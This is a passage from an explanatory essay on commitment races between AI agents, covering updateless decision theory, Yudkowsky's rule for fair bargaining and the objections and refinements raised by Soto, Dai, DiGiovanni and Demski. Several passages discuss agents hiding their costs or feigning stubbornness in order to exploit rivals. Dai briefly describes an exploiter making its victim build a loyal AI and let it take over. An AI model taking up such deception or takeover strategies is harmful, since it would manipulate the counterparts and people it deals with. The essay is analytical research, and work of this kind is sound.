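An updateless agent would not always choose Yudkowsky's rule. If more than 60% of rivals stubbornly claim 60, B does better to claim 40 without looking. B could instead look, always accept 60, and accept a claim of 99 slightly less than 60 times in 99. Either policy gets B 40 from everyone, but the second also prepares B better for other claims. The best rule therefore depends on B's prior about how common stubborn rivals are, and rivals would gain if B came to believe that more than 60% are stubborn.

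The same approach works in Chicken. With the payoffs used in the first section, suppose B swerves if A swerves, and goes straight slightly more than one time in eleven if A has thrown out its steering wheel. Throwing out the wheel then gives A slightly less on average than the 0 it would get if both swerved. Against a stubborn A, B averages about −1.8, compared with −1 for always swerving and −10 for always going straight. If each driver's payoff from a crash were −1,000 instead, B would need to go straight only about one time in a thousand, and would still average about −2 against a stubborn A.

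To set these probabilities, B has to know how much A would lose in a clash. If B believes that both sides would lose 1,000, it will accept nearly every claim of 60. If A would actually lose nothing, it will profit from the claim. So A has a reason to hide how little it would lose.

#### Rivals that commit before they know whom they will meet

Yudkowsky's rule removes A's gain from a greedy claim but barely penalizes it. This is enough to deter A if A knows which rule it faces, but an agent in a commitment race may bind itself before it knows whom it will meet. If a tenth of the agents it might meet always yield and the rest follow the rule, a claim of 99 averages almost 55, while a claim of 50 earns 50. The greedy claim does better whenever any of the agents always yield. If the rest were instead blind and claimed 50, a claim of 99 would average only 9.9, and it would beat a claim of 50 only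 if more than half of all agents yielded.

B can restore some deterrence by refusing more often. Suppose B refuses often enough that A's average payoff falls by one unit for every ten it claims above 50. Claiming 99 then earns A about 45 from B, so it beats claiming 50 only if more than 9% of agents yield. B still averages 32.7 against a stubborn rival that claims 60, down from 33.3.

Kokotajlo thinks realistic agents will tend to have defenses against exploitation, because they rarely begin as pure consequentialists and evolution or learning will have favored resistance. That would make greedy commitments less attractive. He agrees that an agent worthy of being called rational would probably handle commitment races much as Yudkowsky described, but he worries about the systems people will actually build. Someone who looks up an account of rationality will find causal decision theory or best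 responses to an opponent. These work well in many settings, but a system built on them might already be caught in a race by the time it could change itself.

### Punishing the fairness standard

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, objected that a rival could shift the contest to the standards of fairness. B's rule gives A a reason to accept B's standard. But A could examine that standard and punish B according to how far it is from A's own, which would give B a reason to change it.

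Suppose A thinks 60 for itself and 40 for B is fair. A adopts the rule of claiming 60 from any B that always accepts 60, and 99 from any other. If B insists on 50, it accepts the claim of 99 about half the time and averages half a unit, whereas it would get 40 if it always accepted 60. A loses almost nothing by punishing this B, because A averages just under 50 whether it claims 60 or 99. If B refuses more often, as above, A loses about 5 units by punishing, but it might be willing to accept that loss, just as B is willing to lose its share when it refuses.

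Each side then designs its rule to make the other give way, and they cannot both succeed. Soto argued that B's choice depends on whether it thinks the rival is more likely to adapt to B's policy or to have chosen a policy that B should adapt to. He thought that early beliefs determine this and that they will differ between agents.

Yudkowsky denied that highly intelligent agents would play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level takes $9 of the $10. He expects them to choose policies that don't reward an opponent for trying to be more sophisticated. If an opponent did play that way, Yudkowsky would refuse every offer below $9, however sophisticated the opponent was.

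Soto granted that a superintelligence could adopt such a policy, but asked why most of them would. The principle that nobody should gain by being more sophisticated is itself a standard of fairness, though a more abstract one, and agents could disagree about it too. He also pointed out that refusing hurts both sides. The opponent loses its $9, but the refuser gives up $1 and whatever it might have won from other players by being aggressive.

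Wei Dai also doubted that Yudkowsky's answer generalizes. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai had thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 and said that others had got stuck at about the same place. He considered it plausible that there is no clean solution, and that agents will try to win races as cleverly as they can, with some trading and cooperation mixed in. Yudkowsky replied that there was a basic structural problem that he did not know how to resolve either. He had described properties that a solution should have, but had not claimed to have derived one.

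#### Whether agents will converge

The dispute would hardly matter if all sufficiently capable agents reasoned alike, because they would settle on the same standard. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) sees no strong reason to expect this. When each agent commits under uncertainty about the other, their decision procedures might not be similar enough to coordinate their demands. He still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only that particular arguments for this are overconfident.

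In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni distinguishes a decision theory from a decision procedure, which is the whole process that takes an agent from its evidence to its choice. Two agents may both aim to be updateless but describe the bargaining problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or approximate ideal reasoning differently. He suggests that rational agents form several clusters, and that only agents in the same cluster can predict one another accurately from similarity alone.

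Bob's earlier bargains may not help Alice much in forecasting his program either. He has probably revised his beliefs since, and those bargains may have had lower stakes or stronger institutions around them. DiGiovanni concludes that it is a mistake to assume AI bargainers will reach an equilibrium, because each has an incentive to commit before it has learned enough about the other.

These arguments show that convergence is not guaranteed, but it may still be likely. The experiment in Copenhagen showed that an equal split of 100 identical units is easy to converge on. A fair division is much less obvious when the parties value things differently, as in the conflict between the two bargaining solutions. Soto argued that more intelligence may not solve this, because smarter bargainers get better both at coordinating and at taking a little more. Similarly, a smarter Go player finds it easier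 to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

### Whether information can harm a well-designed agent

In 2024 Soto argued that there is a fundamental trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of not letting one's actions depend on what one learns. Some readers thought that good design could remove this trade-off. One of them proposed building agents to which no information is hazardous, so that they would never give anything up to avoid learning a truth about the world or a rival. If such an agent finds that its rival has committed to going straight, nothing forces it to swerve. At that moment, it may even exist only in a simulation that the rival is running to find out whether bullying will work.

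This reader also suggested that an agent treat its reluctance to learn something as a diagnostic. If the agent calculates that an observation has negative value, it has found a situation in which it would respond badly, and it can correct that response. At worst it can do what it would have done without the information, so knowing should never hurt.

Soto replied that an agent with this property never benefits from being able to commit, because it already acts as it would have committed to act. He thought only a completely updateless agent fits that description, and that complete updatelessness is undesirable because it locks in any mistakes in the prior. An agent also can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on all the facts, including those about rivals, and a rival can exploit that dependence.

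An agent could avoid the problem if it knew exactly when each piece of information would be useful. If some digit of pi were useful only for answering a question on a quiz show, the agent could commit to computing it during the show and forgetting it afterwards. But Soto argues that agents usually don't know in advance which situations they will face or which facts will matter.

The reader and Soto disagree mostly about timing. The reader is right that once an agent has fixed a good rule, looking at a rival's commitment cannot make it behave worse than the rule prescribes. But Soto is also right that if the agent is still working out its rule, what it learns about rivals can change the rule it chooses.

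Another participant suggested updating on the results of computation but not on observations, so that an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Rivals could sometimes exploit what the agent had worked out, but the participant was willing to accept those losses. Soto answered that there is no sharp line between computing and observing, and that rivals might still exploit agents that update on what they compute. When rivals never make contact, an agent that updates on its own reasoning is a yielding agent.

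### Why the race can return

An ideal updateless agent would start with a complete prior and compute its best rule instantly. A real agent improves its beliefs by thinking, so it has to decide when they are good enough to hold fixed. Dai's trade-off between stopping too early and thinking too long, discussed earlier, is about when to do this.

In the demand game, B should always accept a claim of 60 if more than 60% of rivals stubbornly make it. Suppose B begins by believing that 30% do. If it fixes its rule now, it accepts 60 slightly less than five times in six and expects to average 45. If it thinks further first, it will discover how many rivals have really committed to 60. Rivals that foresee this may commit in such numbers that B finds the share is above 60%, always accepts, and gets 40.

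With these numbers, B does well to fix its rule early. Even if 70% of rivals turn out to be stubborn, the early rule still averages 38.3, only 1.7 less than the rule B would have chosen with full knowledge. A mistaken prior can do much more harm. If B is convinced that nearly everyone yields, the best rule by its prior is to claim 99 and never back down, and when two such agents meet, both get nothing. Updatelessness therefore protects an agent from being manipulated through what it learns, but the agent can still do badly if its prior is wrong.

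Kokotajlo wrote his original post after concluding, in conversation with Demski, that updateless agents could still end up in commitment races. Even an agent that never updates on observations has to build up its hypotheses gradually by reasoning, so it can be earlier or later than others in logical time. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would easily reach efficient bargains without falling into commitment races.

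It is unclear whether updateless agents would be common in the long run. Soto compared an agent that stakes everything on its prior to a gambler who always makes the bet with the highest expected value and eventually goes broke. Agents that update avoid clashes and so may survive longer, but they may also lose most of their resources to rivals that exploit them. He did not know which effect would be stronger in AI training or in competition between AI systems.

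#### Conditional commitments and their exceptions

An agent might try to reduce the risk of an early mistake by committing conditionally, for example to claim 50 unless a listed circumstance arises. An updateless rule is in effect a complete set of such conditions. According to DiGiovanni, conditional commitments can deal with failures to plan for basic contingencies. But agents still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's, which can leave them with incompatible demands.

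*Taboo "equilibrium"* works through one natural condition. Bob's program makes an initial demand, checks whether it is compatible with the demand of Alice's program, and lowers it if not. The check seems to prevent clashes, but it gives Alice an incentive to make her program demand more from any program that contains it. Bob may therefore prefer to leave the check out and accept the risk of a clash.

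In the demand game, suppose Bob claims 50 and falls back to 40 if the claims clash. A responsive Alice sees the fallback and claims 60, so Bob gets 40 from her, as he does from any rival who stubbornly claims 60. Without the fallback, responsive rivals claim 50, and if 15% of rivals stubbornly claim 60, Bob averages 42.5. If Bob's program instead falls back in slightly less than five out of six clashes, responsive rivals still claim 50, and he averages just under 47.5. Randomizing works against rivals that work out what the program will do, but not against a rival that demands more from any program containing a fallback, however rarely the program uses it.

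Every exception needs the same scrutiny, because rivals can get a better deal by fitting its description. The exception for rivals that commit in ignorance failed for this reason. Kokotajlo considered a broader approach in which an agent maximizes expected utility but refuses any action that its own classifier labels as being exploited. The agent would then not have to list every case in advance. He acknowledged that rivals might look for exploitative arrangements that the classifier misses, and that the classifier might block good deals.

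Another participant objected that refusing exploitation doesn't protect an agent from rivals that carry out threats even when doing so hurts them. Such rivals aren't necessarily foolish, since they may have made the threat when it looked worthwhile by their priors, and they may avoid revising those priors for fear of losing bargaining power. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent that never gives in can still be harmed, although its rival gains nothing from the threat. He remained optimistic overall.

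Dai was less hopeful because people often give in to threats, even bluffs, and AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may do the same. A successful exploiter could also take far more than exploiters can today, because victims now have to be kept alive and reasonably content to be useful. It could demand that its victim build an AI system loyal to the exploiter and let that system take over. Kokotajlo replied that most people would pay a ransom for a relative, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it.

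### Open-minded updatelessness

A list of conditions covers only possibilities the agent has thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin address this gap in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They distinguish being uncertain about a hypothesis from being unaware of it, like someone playing a board game without knowing that one of its rules exists. Unaware agents assign the hypothesis no probability, so their rules don't cover it. Macé and colleagues worry that commitment races could push early AI systems into adopting updateless rules while still unaware of some possibilities, such as the attitudes to fairness their counterparts might hold.

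A closed-minded updateless agent ignores new hypotheses and keeps to its plan. When an open-minded one becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to the one it should have had at the outset, had it been aware of that possibility. Among the rules consistent with what it has already done, it then switches to the one that is best by the revised prior. It still does not update on its observations in the usual way.

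In the example, Alice at first knows only of the normal predictor, which does whatever is best given her rule. She plans to dare regardless and expects the predictor to swerve. When she sees the predictor dare, she realizes it might be crazy. Let *p* be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to a crazy predictor. If *p* is above 1/10, her revised rule is to swerve.

A normal predictor can foresee this and dare. Its daring makes Alice aware of crazy predictors, so she swerves and gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the normal predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call this exploitation of her growing awareness. They define a second kind of open-minded agent, which revises its rule only if doing so would not make it exploitable in this way.

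The table gives Alice's average payoff by her revised prior. The first column of payoffs is for an agent that always follows the rule that is best according to that prior, and the second is for one that refuses to be exploitable.

| Revised prior for a crazy predictor | Follows the best rule | Refuses to be exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 (dares) | −0.5 (dares) |
| 20% | −1 (swerves) | −2 (dares) |
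| 50% | −1 (swerves) | −5 (dares) |

Macé and colleagues prefer the agent that follows the best rule. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited that too. On this view, she accepts being exploited in order to insure against a crash, and learning about crazy predictors later doesn't make the exploitation more objectionable.

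Kokotajlo asked what the proposal achieves if rivals can influence one another's awareness. A rival could threaten an open-minded agent with something it had never considered. The agent would not update on the threat, but it would become aware that such threats exist, revise its prior and give in. Agents would then race to make startling commitments. A defender of the proposal answered that rivals gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start. Open-minded agents could also think longer before committing, because they would not fear that broadening their awareness would put them at a disadvantage.

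The answer works only if the revised prior is independent of the rival's behavior. Alice has to estimate how likely crazy predictors were from the beginning, without letting the predictor in front of her raise the estimate. Macé and colleagues leave open how she should make this estimate. If she gave every type equal probability, a crazy predictor would get 50% and she would swerve. She might instead consider what evolutionary processes produce her counterparts, and reach a much lower figure. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular principle, preserves the ratios between the probabilities of hypotheses the agent already had, but it doesn't constrain the probability of the new hypothesis, which almost entirely determines Alice's decision.

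An open-minded agent may also want to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues list reasons, such as wanting to save computation or fearing that it will acquire beliefs it would not now endorse. Another reason is that rivals may treat closed-minded agents differently, because their rules could be easier to simulate and therefore more effective as commitments. If so, the agent again gains by closing its mind before its rival does.

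### Later work on revising the prior

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that updateless agents have trouble learning even when they have no rivals. It starts from a standard puzzle in which a reliable predictor flips a coin. On heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it foresees that you would hand over $100 on tails. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays on tails.

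Demski then supposes that the predictor returns every week, forever, and always uses the same coin flip. An updateless agent keeps paying, because its prior still gives heads a 50% chance. By the hundredth week, this looks like wasting money for the benefit of a world that does not exist. An agent with a broad prior also gives some weight to strange worlds where it would be rewarded for behaving oddly in this one, and those worlds could keep distorting its choices however much it observes.

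Someone who insists on following the prior can reply that the agent's own beliefs justify these sacrifices. Demski responds that agents are also uncertain about which prior they ought to have. An AI system unsure which of two priors represents human beliefs should find out rather than keep acting on a 50:50 mixture that could be disastrous. He considered requiring agents to eventually take each fact into account, but did not firmly endorse this as a standard of rationality.

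The puzzle resembles B's position in repeated meetings with a stubborn A that claims 60. By refusing slightly more than one time in six, B gives up almost 7 units per meeting to deter a responsive rival that it is not facing. If B eventually learned that A is stubborn and began accepting every time, it would keep those units. But a responsive A could pretend to be stubborn until B was fooled. A would lose almost nothing by pretending, since claiming 60 earns it just under 50 on average under B's rule, and afterwards it would collect 60 each time.

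Updateless agents also might not stay as they are if they could modify themselves. Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing they would, and he suspected that an agent with a broad prior would change itself out of ignorance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when expected utility maximizers keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory. Whether an agent would change itself affects B's credibility, because a rival that reads B's rule also needs to know whether B will keep it.

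*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns open-mindedness into a definite procedure. It treats an agent's hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they cannot agree, the agent acts as an ordinary updating agent would. Otherwise, the agent picks the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, which is the Nash bargaining solution. No hypothesis does worse than it would under ordinary updating.

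In Demski's example, an AI system gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that people value puppies and that they value rainbows, and will soon be able to observe which is correct. Under either hypothesis, people also care about what the system would have done in the other world. If they value rainbows, making rainbows is worth 100 in each world, and if they value puppies, making puppies is worth 90 in each world. An updateless system always makes rainbows, for an average value of 100, while matching its output to the world it observes averages only 95. The bargaining procedure guarantees the puppy hypothesis the 90 it would get from a system that updates, so the system makes puppies if it finds that people value puppies.

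Demski points out that the procedure works badly when, of two hypotheses, one can gain only if the other loses. The product of gains is then never positive, so the procedure does not favor even an improvement that would benefit all the other hypotheses.

The demand game raises a similar difficulty, although Demski does not discuss it. Suppose B's two hypotheses are that A stubbornly claims 60 and that A is responsive. Under ordinary updating B yields, which earns 40 if A is stubborn and 1 if A is responsive. B can never earn more than 40 from a stubborn A, so no policy can improve on yielding under that hypothesis. Yudkowsky's rule would earn B only 33.3 from a stubborn A, so the procedure rejects it. The best policy the procedure allows is to accept 60 every time and resist larger claims, which earns 40 under both hypotheses. But the product of gains is then zero, the same as for plain yielding,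 so the procedure gives B no reason to resist.

The wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, lists only three posts on the idea: the original 2023 proposal and two later posts by Demski.
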